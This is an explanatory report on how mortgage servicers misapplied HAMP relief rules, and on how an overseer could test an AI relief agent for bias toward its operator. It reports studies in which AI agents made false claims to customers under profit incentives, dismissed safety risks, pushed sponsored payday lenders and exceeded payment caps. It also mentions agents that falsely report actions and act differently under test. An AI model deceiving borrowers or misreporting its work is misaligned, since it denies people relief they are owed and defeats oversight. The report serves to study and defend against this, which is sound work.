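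More servicers could change the discount rate, which converts future payments into today's money. A higher rate reduces the value of distant payments most. Modifications usually spread payments over more years, so a higher rate tends to make a modification look worse than a foreclosure sale. Servicers could add a premium to the rate only for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not back.

Holden and colleagues examined 69,625 loans that servicers had submitted through Treasury's website from October 2010. Of the loans with no premium, 93.5 percent passed, compared with 73.3 percent of those with the full premium. This gap overstates the premium's effect, because the first group includes Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, which had an easier pass mark. Excluding them lowers the no-premium pass rate to about 90 percent. The remaining gap is large, but the two groups may have differed in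 other ways.

SIGTARP reran the test on 51 loans that Ocwen and Wells Fargo had refused, changing only the premium. With no premium, 27 passed. Lowering the premium from 2.5 to 1.5 points was enough for 17 of them to pass.

The premium does not prove that servicers acted in their own interest. Bank of America told SIGTARP that investors wanted a higher rate, and Wells Fargo said that the cost of capital for its largest mortgage portfolio exceeded even the rate with the full premium. But JPMorgan dropped its premium once investors had grown used to HAMP, and by 2012 only four of more than a hundred servicers still added one. Treasury did not question a servicer's reasons as long as the premium stayed within the limit. SIGTARP recommended abolishing the premium, and Treasury replied that such premiums were traditional in this kind of modelling. A simpler fix, compatible with both positions,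 is for the investor to choose the rate and give reasons for it before the servicer sees any applications.

Changes to a single loan's figures are harder to notice than a premium that applies to every loan. In a training script, the Washington State Department of Commerce (2016) warned that small adjustments to the redefault rate, the house value or income could make a loan pass or fail without anyone easily seeing why. Both borrowers and lenders could make such adjustments.

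### What SIGTARP found in 149 files

SIGTARP began the audit after nine senators asked whether servicers were applying the test correctly. It chose three large servicers, Ocwen, Wells Fargo and GMAC Mortgage, partly because of complaints to its hotline. It picked 50 loans from each, varied by location, date and balance, and added eight complaints that members of the public had sent through Congress. It could test 149 of these cases, which the servicers had evaluated between August 2009 and January 2011. The auditors compared 36 inputs in each case with the servicer's records and recalculated the borrower's income.

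About 19 percent of the 5,364 inputs checked were wrong or had no support in the records. The servicers could produce accurate and documented inputs for only two of the 149 applications. The records were so poor that SIGTARP couldn't determine how many of these borrowers the servicers had wrongly refused.

Treasury objected that the sample was too small, came from too few servicers and was out of date. SIGTARP had deliberately targeted its sample and acknowledged that the results could not be projected to other loans, so the 19 percent does not estimate the error rate across HAMP. The missing records still matter, because three of the program's largest servicers could not show how they had reached decisions about people's homes.

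The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in 2010 that 15 of the 20 largest servicers were not running the test as HAMP required. Treasury's 2011 reviews found income errors at each of the ten largest servicers, with error rates from 6 to 33 percent.

Automation caused one of these faults. When a borrower sent in verified income, the servicer was supposed to rerun the test, changing only the income and the figures that depended on it. Many servicers' systems also updated the credit score or house value. According to MortgageOrb, a Freddie Mac official warned that those updates alone could turn a pass into a failure. Treasury barred servicers with faulty in-house models from using the test to refuse anyone until they had fixed the models.

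A relief agent connected to live data could easily repeat this mistake. The operator should store every input from the first run. The agent should change an input only when the rule allows it, and should record the reason for each change.

### Most refusals came before the formula

By March 2012, servicers had refused 3.2 million homeowners. The NPV test was the reason for 160,870 of those refusals, about 5 percent. Most of the others resulted from earlier judgments about paperwork, income and eligibility. Holden and colleagues call the NPV model the most thoroughly monitored component of HAMP, so the closest monitoring was of a step that caused few of the refusals.

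The formula still matters, since 160,870 households is a large number. But a servicer that wanted to refuse had little need to change the redefault rate when it could find an application incomplete or calculate a different income. An AI agent that ran the NPV test perfectly could still make most of its refusals on other grounds. An overseer should therefore go through the whole application and decide who settles each open question.

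A rule should settle a question when one answer can serve for nearly all borrowers, especially if the operator would profit from a different answer. The agent can handle tasks whose result a second reader could check against the file, such as adding up pay slips. A person should decide when the facts don't fit the written categories, or when a mistake could cost someone their home. On that basis, the discretion in a HAMP-style program could be divided as follows:

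| Step | Discretion the rules left | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Which form of relief to mention | Rule: offer the full application before any repayment plan |
| Documents | Whether a paper is good enough | Rule for the list; agent for the matching; a person before closing the file |
| Risk of default | Whether a borrower who is still paying will soon default | Agent gathers the evidence; a person decides |
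| Income | How to count overtime, seasonal work or self-employment | Rule for the averaging period; agent for the sums; a person if records conflict |
| House value | Which valuation to use, and from what date | Rule |
| Discount and redefault rates | Whether to depart from the standard figures | Rule, set by the investor or public funder |
| Terms | Whether to forgive principal | Rule, or the investor's decision |
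| Negative NPV result | Whether to modify anyway | A person, with the investor's consent |
| End of the trial | Whether the borrower has paid as agreed | Rule for what counts as payment; agent for the check; a person for disputes |
| Removal from the program | Whether three payments are really missing | Agent checks the account; a person confirms before removal |

HAMP fixed the order of steps for setting new terms. The servicer added unpaid interest and certain costs to the balance, cut the interest rate to as low as 2 percent, extended the term to as long as 40 years and then deferred part of the principal, stopping once the payment reached 31 percent of income. Forgiving principal remained optional. In the training module *Base Net Present Value (NPV) Model (v 5.0)* (Making Home Affordable, 2012), Treasury only "encouraged" servicers to modify a loan when the version with principal reduction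 passed and the standard version failed. Leaving this decision to servicers was a poor choice because forgiving principal permanently lowers their fees.

Income is probably the hardest row to get right. A rule that counts average overtime over the past twelve months will be wrong for someone whose employer has just ended overtime. But across many borrowers it will overstate some incomes and understate others, and the operator can't choose the period that suits it in each case. The agent can also flag a file in which the latest pay differs from the average by more than, say, 15 percent. The flag should automatically send the file to a person. If the agent chooses when to hand a case over, the operator's wish to save on staff and any leaning the model has in ambiguous cases can influence that choice.

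### Rules against judgment in unusual hardship

HAMP's designers had practical reasons to prefer a standard rule. Servicers faced a surge in delinquent loans and had little experience evaluating them. With a single test, they could process loans in bulk and treat borrowers alike across servicers. The test also gave investors some protection. The designers left second mortgages and credit card debts out of the model, although they knew that including them would improve accuracy. Servicers did not have this information for every borrower and would have needed auditable methods to interpret it. The extra paperwork would also have burdened some borrowers more than others.

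A rule this simple serves people with unusual circumstances poorly. Suppose a borrower owes $1,500 a month and normally earns $5,000, but is living on $3,000 in disability pay after surgery. The employer has confirmed in writing that the borrower will return to work in four months. If the rule uses current income, the payment is 50 percent of income, and HAMP's terms would cut it to $930 for years. If the rule uses normal income, the payment is 30 percent, and the borrower fails the main eligibility test. Four months of forbearance would be better for both the borrower and the investor than either result, and a sensible employee would see this at once.

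An employee with the same freedom could also put the borrower on a repayment plan because it earns the servicer more, and call that judgment. HAMP limited this risk by allowing judgment after the NPV test to add relief but not take it away. This protects borrowers better than investors, because a servicer may grant the extra relief mainly on the loans that earn it the most, as Diop and Zheng's findings on fees suggest.

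A workable compromise is to let a person depart from the rule in the borrower's favour, with a written reason and the investor's consent. The overseer can then compare these departures with what the operator earned from them. A borrower who passes the test should get the modification unless they choose something else, so the borrower in the example could accept forbearance but no one could impose it. If the same kind of hardship keeps appearing, the overseer can add it to the rule. A documented absence from work with a fixed end date, for example, is common enough to have its own rule.

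Rules can be wrong about ordinary borrowers as well. The HAMP model predicted that redefault would rise among people whose original payments took a very large share of their income, even though they received the biggest payment cuts. Holden and colleagues checked 361,577 early permanent modifications and found the reverse. Among borrowers who had been paying more than 65 percent of their income, 1.7 percent were at least 90 days behind after six months, compared with 10.7 percent of those who had been paying 35 percent or less. Six months is too short to show how many will eventually redefault, but the model may well have been too pessimistic about the most burdened borrowers. Because servicers shared one model, its builders could find the bias in the data and correct it for everyone, which would be much harder if the same bias were spread across thousands of separate judgments.

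### Software that refused eligible borrowers for years

Such an error can be corrected only if someone looks for it and then acts. Wells Fargo used software to decide who qualified for modifications under HAMP and under Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's rules. In a quarterly filing in August 2018, the bank disclosed that the software had miscalculated attorneys' fees for some borrowers in foreclosure. The bank never charged borrowers the wrong fees, but it used them to decide who qualified. It had wrongly refused, or failed to offer, modifications to about 625 customers, and had completed foreclosure on about 400 of them. It set aside $8 million to compensate them.

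That November, Fortune (2018) reported that the bank had raised its count to 870 customers and about 545 foreclosures. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, reported about 3,200 affected mortgage accounts and $77.2 million in compensation. The CFPB's count covers all "incorrect loss-mitigation outcomes", which may be a broader category than wrongful refusals.

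The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) also describes how the error lasted so long. According to the order, the bank noticed the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it did not affect borrowers' chances of a modification, but tried to correct the calculation anyway. In March 2018 the bank found that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer some borrowers modifications. Its first public filing on the matter, five months later, nevertheless said the error had been corrected in October 2015. The dates may refer to different faults, since the CFPB mentions errors in more than one formula. Wells Fargo accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

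Overstated legal fees led to refusals even though a more expensive foreclosure makes modification look better in the NPV formula. Most likely, the software also added the fees to the balance of the modified loan. A larger balance would require bigger concessions to reach an affordable payment, and Holden and colleagues found that loans needing bigger concessions passed less often. An overseer therefore needs to rerun the decisions with the correct figure rather than rely on intuition about which way an error pushed them.

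Wells Fargo maintained that there was no clear causal link between the error and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers' Mortgage Loans* (2018). These borrowers were entitled to a chance to keep their homes. Some would probably have redefaulted and lost them anyway, but nobody can now tell which.

Fixed code can also fail in simpler ways. From 2013 to 2018, the bank wrongly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead and so never assessed them for a type of modification that required no application.

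The usual checks could easily miss a fault like the fee error. Freddie Mac certified a servicer's copy of the NPV model by running a random sample of loans through both the copy and Treasury's original. If Wells Fargo's software calculated the fee before the model ran, both versions would have used the same wrong figure and produced matching results. SIGTARP's sample included the bank's decisions from 2010, when the fault already existed, but attorneys' fees are not among the kinds of error SIGTARP listed. Fewer than sixty of the sampled files came from the bank, so the sample could easily have missed an error that affected a small share of borrowers.

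The bank's controls were also weak. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2021) found that faulty decision tools had harmed borrowers, and that the bank had failed to detect and count wrong modification decisions in time. Its internal audit had not fully covered known problems. The OCC fined the bank $250 million, partly for violating an earlier order, and the bank again neither admitted nor denied the findings.

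A relief agent should still leave the NPV calculation to fixed code, because a language model doing the arithmetic would add another source of error. But the overseer should test the whole process on invented cases with known answers, starting from source documents such as pay slips and legal invoices. The operator should record which version of the software made each decision. When the operator finds a fault, it should rerun every decision the fault could have affected and give the results to the overseer. In 2013 Wells Fargo judged for itself whether its error had harmed anyone, although it would have had to pay if it found harm.

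## Testing whether the agent leans towards its operator

With a written rule, an overseer can test whether an agent follows it when the operator would gain from a different answer. HAMP's inspectors could only review decisions servicers had already made. They could not have an employee judge the same file twice, once with a bonus at stake and once without, because the employee would remember the first answer. An agent starts each run afresh unless the operator gives it a memory, so the overseer can run one file many times under two sets of instructions. Any consistent difference between the results must come from the instructions.

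Researchers have used this method on language models in customer service, sales and office work. The results vary so much from model to model that an overseer has to test the agent the operator intends to use.

### False claims when the entitlement is clear

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and three other American universities describe a test called KnownLieBench in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). They put 18 models in the role of a customer-service agent at an invented company. The 112 cases cover retail refunds, airline refunds, rental deposits, subscription cancellations, billing disputes, health-insurance claims, vehicle recalls and debt collection. In 64 cases, a real law or a retailer's published policy entitles the customer to what they want. In the other 48, the company is right to refuse.

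A false statement can come from ignorance as well as from a conflict of interest. So before each conversation, the researchers gave the model the policy and the customer's record, with no customer present and nothing at stake, and asked what the company owed. They scored a conversation only if the model had answered correctly. When the customer had a valid claim, the 16 models with published results answered correctly between 89 and 100 percent of the time.

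The agent then talked with a simulated customer for up to ten turns and took a final action in a mock company system, such as refunding a card. Each case ran under three sets of private instructions. The neutral instructions were to follow the policy accurately. The incentive instructions included a business goal that conflicted with the customer's claim, but didn't mention lying. The third set of instructions was to deny the claim, and it included examples of plausible excuses. Another model, GPT-5.1, then read the transcript and recorded a false statement only if it could quote the agent making one.

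The same 16 models made false claims in at most 2.1 percent of scored conversations under neutral instructions. The average for all 18 models was about a quarter under the incentive and about 69 percent under the instruction to deceive.

Few models were close to that average of a quarter. Six made false claims in fewer than 5 percent of conversations under the incentive, and eleven did so in more than 20 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the worst, at 52 to 54 percent. GPT-5.5 made no false claims to customers who were owed something, even when told to, but under the incentive it made at least one to a customer who was owed nothing. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 2 percent under the incentive but reached 36 to 38 percent under the instruction to deceive, so a model that does well with one prompt may do badly with a harsher one.

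In the refund cases, the prompt told the agent to avoid paying cash "by any means available to you in the conversation", which is stronger than the word "incentive" suggests. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes prompts that demand an outcome from prompts that only attach a reward to it, and the refund prompt is the first kind. An agent whose prompt merely mentions the company's costs might make fewer false claims.

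The false claims also varied in seriousness. About a third of those made under the incentive came in conversations where the agent at some point told the customer about the remedy the company owed. Excluding those conversations lowers the false-claim rate from 21.9 to 14.7 percent for the 15 models with full records. A HAMP inspector would recognize many of the remaining claims. Outside debt collection, more than 80 percent of the false claims in each domain invented or misstated a company rule. In debt collection, the agents relied more on pressure and delay. When instructed to deceive, Llama-3.3-70B invented an account review to put off a customer who wanted to cancel a subscription.

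### Customers who trust the agent

The researchers also varied how much the customer trusted the agent at the start. Among the eleven models that made the most false claims, the rate of false claims under the incentive stayed near 38 percent whether trust was low or high. But the customer caught 72 percent of the false claims when trust was low and only 32 percent when it was high. The share of false claims that went unnoticed and got the company what it wanted rose from about 18 to 58 percent.

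The researchers' prompt largely determined the direction of that result, because it told the high-trust customer to accept plausible explanations. A more informative result is that the agents did not make more false claims to trusting customers, although they could have done so without being caught.

The simulated customer could also look up the policy and its own record. A borrower usually can't see how the servicer calculated their income or why it rejected a document, so real borrowers may catch fewer false claims than even the trusting customers did. Complaints would then be a poor measure of how often an agent gives false reasons, and an overseer would have to compare the agent's statements with the borrower's file.

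### Training an agent for the company's goals

An operator can also change an agent by training it further on conversations that ended with the company's preferred outcome. KnownLieBench tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that made false claims in 51 percent of conversations under the incentive. The training left the rate at 50 to 52 percent, depending on the method, while training on conversations that ended with the outcome the company owed lowered it to 40 percent.

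This is weak evidence that training for profit is harmless. Only 10 percent of the untrained model's conversations had ended the way the company wanted, so the researchers had few examples to train on. When they instead selected training conversations by whether the agent had lied, one method raised the success rate of the model's false claims from 41 percent to about 77 percent in conversations with neutral instructions. This happened whether they selected for lies or against them, so the training conversations themselves seem to have mattered more than the goal. Counting only how often the agent lied would not have revealed the change.

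El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They report that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 percent rise in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more promotion of harmful behaviour. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

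The percentage increases in bad behaviour start from low rates. Deceptive marketing rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of sales pitches, or about one more misleading pitch in 300. Some of the paired figures also come from different experiments. The 6.3 percent sales gain comes from a version of Llama whose deceptive pitches rose by 5.7 percent, while the 14.0 percent rise in deceptive pitches comes from a version trained by another method. The election figures combine results from two models. The social media figures come from a single model, whose disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts, but the other model's disinformation fell after training.

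Even so, harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons El and Zou made. Together, the two studies suggest that training for a commercial goal can make an agent less honest, but they don't suggest that the effect is usually large. An operator that tunes a relief agent for cash collected within 90 days should expect the overseer to test the tuned version, because results for the original model may no longer apply.

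### Judgment calls under a profit objective

Many relief decisions depend on questions with no clear answer, such as whether a borrower who is still paying will soon default. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) studied how a profit objective affects judgment in such cases. Eight models played a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer, and each read a document that combined a possible safety problem with reassurance from an in-house expert. In one document, workplace injuries rose from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that four was still below the threshold for notifying the board.

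In a third of the 3,600 trials, the prompt included no objective for the model. In another third, it made profitability the primary objective and warned equally against escalating routine matters and missing real risks. In the remaining trials, it also listed the costs of both mistakes. A panel of three models, one of them among the eight tested, judged whether each answer took the risk seriously or dismissed it.

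With the plain profit objective, answers that dismissed the risk became 6.8 percentage points more common, and recommendations to tell the board fell by 13.9 points, from 74.4 to 60.5 percent. Listing the costs of both mistakes reduced these changes to 5.4 and 8.4 points. For one of the three documents, dismissals rose by only one point while recommendations to tell the board fell by more than ten. An overseer who checked only a relief agent's decisions could similarly miss that it had stopped passing difficult files to a person.

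The models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk more than 99 percent of the time, with or without the profit objective. With that objective, the models more often used financial arguments to dismiss the risk. So a relief agent could mention a borrower's hardship in its notes on every file and still give it little weight.

Here too the models differed widely. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed the risk about 21 points more often under the profit objective, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely changed. In a small follow-up, So let o4-mini reason for longer, and the effect fell to about 3 points. A model that resisted the profit objective could still be dishonest with customers, as Gemini 2.5 Flash made false claims in 9 to 16 percent of KnownLieBench conversations under the incentive.

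### Whether the models were just following instructions

The researcher So argues that a model told to maximize profit is not simply doing its job when it gives risks less weight, because a company with a profit goal does not want its AI to dismiss safety warnings, and the prompt had warned against missing real risks. To compare different objectives, So also ran another 3,240 trials on four models, without the warnings about escalation. Dismissals rose by 8.3 points under the profit objective and by 9.7 points under objectives of efficiency or growth. Under a safety objective they changed by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. According to So, a model that was simply following its instructions would have responded to the safety objective as well.

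That argument is weaker than it looks. The company policies in every prompt already included an instruction to escalate worrying safety trends, so the safety objective may have added little. Each objective also had only 360 trials, which leaves a margin of error of about six points either way, so the test could have missed a modest shift towards caution.

Obeying the operator is a weaker defence for a relief agent, because the investor or public funder sets the rule and the operator has no authority to change it. An eligible borrower who is refused has been wrongly denied, whether or not the agent was obeying the operator. The cause matters more when deciding how to fix the problem. If one sentence in the prompt is responsible, the operator can delete it, but if ordinary business language is enough to cause refusals, the operator may need a different model. An instruction to use "sound business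 judgment" raised dismissals by 7.2 points without mentioning profit.

### Tests closer to lending

The experiment closest to lending tests which product an assistant recommends. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They told models to promote three sponsors, all payday lenders, and then had a user in financial distress ask for help. Ten open models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs.

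Because the prompt told the models to promote these lenders, the result mostly measures whether they follow instructions. It is still relevant to the first contact with a borrower, when Nationstar offered repayment plans instead of HAMP applications. In a separate experiment with flights, the open models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time, but only 1.0 percent of the time when first asked for a neutral comparison table. An operator could have its agent list every form of relief with its monthly payment before recommending one, though nobody has shown that this would work for borrowers in distress.

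Some agents err in the customer's favour. In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had 16 models negotiate with simulated debtors based on real conversations. Many of the models gave away too much to reach an agreement, for example by offering large discounts. In an experiment in *EAIR* (2026), groups of agents handled customer compensation under a fixed cap and exceeded it in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those runs, several agents made payments within their individual limits that were too large in total. Stronger pressure to meet performance targets raised violations from 21 of 30 runs to 26 of 30.

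Errors like these can cost the investor money. A relief agent could also be unfair to one borrower and too generous to the next, and a single error rate would not distinguish between the two errors.

An agent's ordinary mistakes make it harder to tell whether it leans towards its operator. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the work of making new mortgage loans. The best commercial model scored 80.8 percent on a measure that combines missed answers with wrong ones. If a relief agent is about as accurate, it will make many mistakes even with a neutral prompt, and the overseer will have to find out whether the operator's prompt adds to them or changes whom they hurt.

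### How far these results apply to mortgage relief

As of early December 2026, no published experiment has measured whether an agent deciding real mortgage relief favours its operator. KnownLieBench used simulated customers, and each claim was either valid or not. A mortgage borrower, by contrast, may qualify for several forms of relief on different terms, and the case can last for months.

The incentives were also simple. KnownLieBench described its business goal in a few sentences and So's profit objective was one sentence long, whereas an operator's prompt could run to many pages, with goals for speed, cost and customer satisfaction. One sentence might have little effect among so many instructions, or several instructions might push the agent the same way. The experiments don't show which is more likely, so an overseer should not use their rates as forecasts for a relief agent, though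 their methods transfer much better.

### How to test a relief agent before deployment

The overseer should write the test files, because an operator that wrote them could avoid the cases its agent handles badly. Each eligible file needs a matching ineligible one that differs in one decisive fact. For example, two borrowers may be identical except that one lives in the house and the other rents it out. In another pair, one borrower left out a required pay slip, while the other sent it under the wrong label. *InsClaimBench* (2026) applies this idea to insurance, with 3,780 claims in 375 families of related cases.

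A smaller set of files should have no single right answer, such as one for a borrower whose overtime has just ended. These test whether the agent passes uncertain cases to a person. All of the files should look like real applications, since some models behave differently when they recognize a test.

The overseer can save time by having a language model write variations of a file, but the overseer should check them. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) asked models to rewrite real CFPB complaints in different styles without changing any facts. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites. One flagged changes that could affect the outcome in 3.3 percent of them, and the other did so in 11.7 percent.

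Next, the overseer checks whether the agent can determine the right relief. In a separate session, the overseer gives the agent the rule and the file, says nothing about the operator's interests, and asks which relief the borrower qualifies for. If the agent gets a file wrong here, that file cannot show whether the agent leans towards the operator, so the overseer leaves it and its match out of the comparison. The overseer should still report these failures, because a wrongful refusal harms the borrower just as much when it results from incompetence.

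The agent then handles every file under the operator's real system prompt and under a neutral version. The neutral version keeps the relief rule, the tools and the instructions about tone, but omits anything about costs, revenue or targets. A third version can reverse the incentive, so that the operator gains from granting relief. If the agent's mistakes change direction with the incentive, general strictness probably doesn't cause them.

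If training has made the agent favour its operator, comparing prompts will not reveal it, because the same trained model runs under all of them. The overseer can check for this by running the untuned model under the neutral prompt as well. It should also ask for any manuals, examples or stored notes the agent can consult, since an operator could put the incentive there and submit a harmless prompt.

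Each file needs several runs because the same agent can give different answers. When KnownLieBench repeated part of its test, the rate of false claims under the incentive changed by an average of 9 points within a single domain. Each domain had only eight cases with a valid claim. In Priest's study, two versions of one complaint that differed only in style led to different decisions about paying money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. Small differences between prompts can therefore be noise, and adding more files helps more than running the same few again.

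For each run, the overseer scores the decision, the reason given to the borrower and whether the agent passed the file to a person. The overseer should check the servicing system for the decision, because an agent can tell a borrower that it has submitted an application when it has not. The overseer should also check every factual claim in the reason against the rule and the file, and count closing an eligible file as incomplete as a refusal.

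A language model can do most of this scoring if people check a sample. Maier and colleagues found that seemingly minor scoring choices could change a result completely. At first, a length limit cut off their scoring model's answers, and they measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7 percent when earlier work implied about 65 percent. The overseer can plant transcripts with known false reasons to check whether the scoring catches them.

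Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. In KnownLieBench, simulating the customer and scoring the conversations cost about $12 per model for roughly a thousand conversations, not counting the cost of running the agent itself. Mortgage files are longer, but most of the expense would probably be paying experts to write them.

### A worked example

Suppose an overseer writes 106 matched pairs and the agent fails the knowledge check on six, leaving 100 eligible files and 100 ineligible ones. Refusal pays the operator more on half of the eligible files, and modification pays more on the other half, which have higher servicing fees. The agent can see the fee in the loan record. The overseer adds 40 uncertain files and runs everything five times under each prompt, with these invented results:

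| What the overseer counts | Neutral prompt | Operator's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible borrowers refused, where refusal pays more | 10 of 250 (4%) | 45 of 250 (18%) |
| Eligible borrowers refused, where modification pays more | 10 of 250 (4%) | 10 of 250 (4%) |
| Ineligible borrowers approved | 20 of 500 (4%) | 15 of 500 (3%) |
| Refusals of eligible borrowers that gave a false reason | 5 of 20 (25%) | 33 of 55 (60%) |
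| Uncertain files passed to a person | 150 of 200 (75%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The extra refusals of eligible borrowers are all on loans where refusal pays the operator more. If the prompt just made the agent stricter, as the operator could claim, the agent should refuse more borrowers in both eligible groups. The prompt also prevented only five wrong approvals and caused 35 more wrong refusals.

The five runs of one file are not independent, so the overseer should compare results file by file. Suppose that, of the 50 eligible files where refusal pays more, the agent refused relief more often under the operator's prompt in 14, less often in three, and equally often in the rest. If the prompt had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 80 tests, so this result would be fairly strong evidence that the agent leans towards its operator. The false reasons matter even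 without a statistical test, because each one is a specific statement to a borrower that the operator would have to correct.

The overseer can then remove parts of the operator's prompt one at a time and rerun those 50 files. If removing an instruction to close files quickly eliminates the extra refusals, the operator has a simple fix. If the neutral column had shown the same gap between the two groups of eligible borrowers, the cause would more likely be the model or its training, and rewriting the prompt might not help.

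A passing result applies only to the version tested. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45 percent of the time, although the earlier study implied about 71 percent. They think the most likely reason is that OpenAI had changed the model while keeping its name. The operator should therefore lock in the exact version it uses, and the overseer should repeat the test whenever the model, its settings, the prompt or the training changes.

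## Keeping documents, deadlines and stated reasons honest

An overseer who tests an agent before deployment writes the test files and knows what is in them. In live use, the operator's systems assemble each file, and an agent can apply the rule correctly to a file that is wrong. If a borrower's pay slip never reaches the file, the agent may properly close the application as incomplete, and a reviewer who reads only that file will agree with the decision.

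Human staff could get the same result under HAMP, and former employees of one of the program's biggest servicers said under oath that they had done so on instructions.

### What former Bank of America employees said under oath

In June 2013 homeowners suing Bank of America filed sworn statements by seven people who had dealt with HAMP applicants, six at the bank and one at a contractor. The homeowners had made every payment in a trial modification and then received no timely answer about a permanent one. According to ProPublica, the bank had twice as many eligible loans as the next largest servicer when HAMP began.

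William Wilson, an underwriter and manager at the bank from 2010 to 2012, described mass refusals that staff called blitzes. About twice a month, he said, the bank ordered staff to refuse every file whose financial documents were at least 60 days old. One team would refuse between 600 and 1,500 files at a time. Staff then made up a reason, for instance that the homeowner had never sent documents that were in the file. In an excerpt in *Delay and Deny* (2013), a summary by the advocacy coalition Americans for Financial Reform, Wilson says the bank told employees to enter a reason that would justify the refusal to Treasury, which oversaw the program.

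Simone Gordon, a senior collector, said managers told staff to deny having received documents and trial payments. Admitting receipt would "open a can of worms", because the bank then had to assess the application within 30 days and had too few people to do it. She also said collectors earned a $500 bonus for placing ten or more accounts into foreclosure in a month, including accounts whose owners had completed a trial. Erika Brown, who worked in customer service, said the bank regularly failed to record finished modifications in its computer system and then foreclosed on some of those borrowers. Bert Sheeks, the contractor's employee, said his department received daily lists of hundreds or thousands of files to close and had to find any pretext for closing them.

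The bank replied that each statement was "rife with factual inaccuracies" and that it had modified more loans than any other bank. The statements need some caution because the homeowners' lawyers had filed them to help win class-action status, as Alix's *Former Employees* notes, and the bank had not yet given its full answer in court. But the witnesses held different jobs, and five of the seven said the bank encouraged them to mislead customers. A former employee of another servicer, Litton Loan Servicing, had separately described "denial sweeps" to reduce its backlog. Litton's owner, Goldman Sachs, disputed that account without giving details.

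It is less clear why the bank would have done this. Gordon said staff learned that their job was to maximize fees by dragging out applications, which fits Levitin and Twomey's example of profit from delay. A shortage of staff could explain much of the rest. Wilson said an underwriter commonly had 400 applications waiting. At eight decisions a day, clearing them would take ten weeks, so a pay slip that arrived today would be more than 60 days old before anyone looked at it. Papers would expire without anyone planning it. The bonuses and the invented reasons are much harder to explain by a backlog.

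In September 2013 Judge Rya Zobel refused to certify the class, so the court never decided the homeowners' claims as a group. She thought the claims might well have merit but depended on too many facts specific to each borrower. What a borrower had sent, and when, is one such fact, and few people keep proof of it. Borrowers refused relief by an AI agent might find it easier to sue together, since the same system prompt would have applied to all of them.

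### Ocwen's misdated letters

A wrong date can take away a borrower's rights even if every document is in order. In October 2014, New York's Department of Financial Services wrote to Ocwen that the company's systems had backdated possibly hundreds of thousands of letters. Many of them denied a loan modification and were dated more than 30 days before Ocwen mailed them. Borrowers had 30 days from the printed date to appeal, so their time had run out before the letter arrived. In other letters, the deadline for borrowers facing foreclosure to catch up on their payments had already passed.

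Ocwen blamed its software and said it knew of 283 borrowers in New York who had received letters with incorrect dates. Its chief executive, Ronald Faris, said in an open letter that the system had dated each letter to when the decision to write it was made, and that some letters weren't created until much later. He said the gap was usually three days or less. This plausibly explains how the error began, but not why it lasted. According to the department, an Ocwen employee had warned a vice president for compliance about the dates in November 2013. Ocwen agreed to pay $150 million in December 2014 to settle the department's wider investigation.

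A relief agent could easily reproduce this fault. Suppose the agent drafts a refusal on March 2, an employee approves it on March 24, and the letter keeps the draft's date. If the borrower has 14 days from that date to appeal, the deadline passed on March 16, before the refusal was even approved. This can happen without anyone lying, and the file would still look normal.

### Citi's demands for paperwork

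Servicers can also wear borrowers down by asking for unnecessary documents. In January 2017 the CFPB took action against CitiMortgage, Citi's mortgage servicer, for sending letters that demanded dozens of documents and forms from about 41,000 borrowers who had asked for help. Many of these documents were irrelevant to the application or ones CitiMortgage already had. The company had to pay about $17 million in compensation, or roughly $415 per borrower, and a $3 million penalty.

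Document requests can keep borrowers from getting relief without any employee lying. The servicer sends everyone the same long list, some borrowers give up, and the file then shows that they failed to complete the application. An overseer who counts false statements would find none, so a better check is to take each document the servicer asked for and look for the part of the decision that depended on it.

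### The federal deadlines and their gaps

Regulation X, the federal rule on mortgage servicing, has set deadlines for these steps since January 2014. The main ones are in section 1024.41, *Loss mitigation procedures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A borrower can sue to enforce them.

| Step | What has to happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The servicer confirms receipt in writing and lists anything missing | 5 business days, if the application arrives at least 45 days before a foreclosure sale |
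| Completion | The borrower sends the missing papers | A "reasonable date" that the servicer sets |
| Decision | The servicer considers every available form of relief and answers in writing | 30 days from a complete application, if it arrives more than 37 days before a sale |
| Borrower's reply | The borrower accepts or rejects an offer | At least 14 days, or 7 if the complete application arrived less than 90 days before a sale |
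| Appeal | The borrower contests the refusal of a modification | 14 days from the servicer's answer, if the complete application arrived at least 90 days before a sale |
| Answer to the appeal | Different staff review the case | 30 days |

In most cases the servicer also can't begin foreclosure until the borrower is more than 120 days behind. The regulation governs how the servicer decides, but it doesn't entitle any borrower to relief and leaves the conditions for relief to the investor.

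The servicer's 30 days to decide still start only when the application is complete. The servicer must use reasonable diligence to obtain the documents, but it decides what is missing. Gordon described the same arrangement under HAMP, where the deadline gave an understaffed bank a reason to deny receiving the documents.

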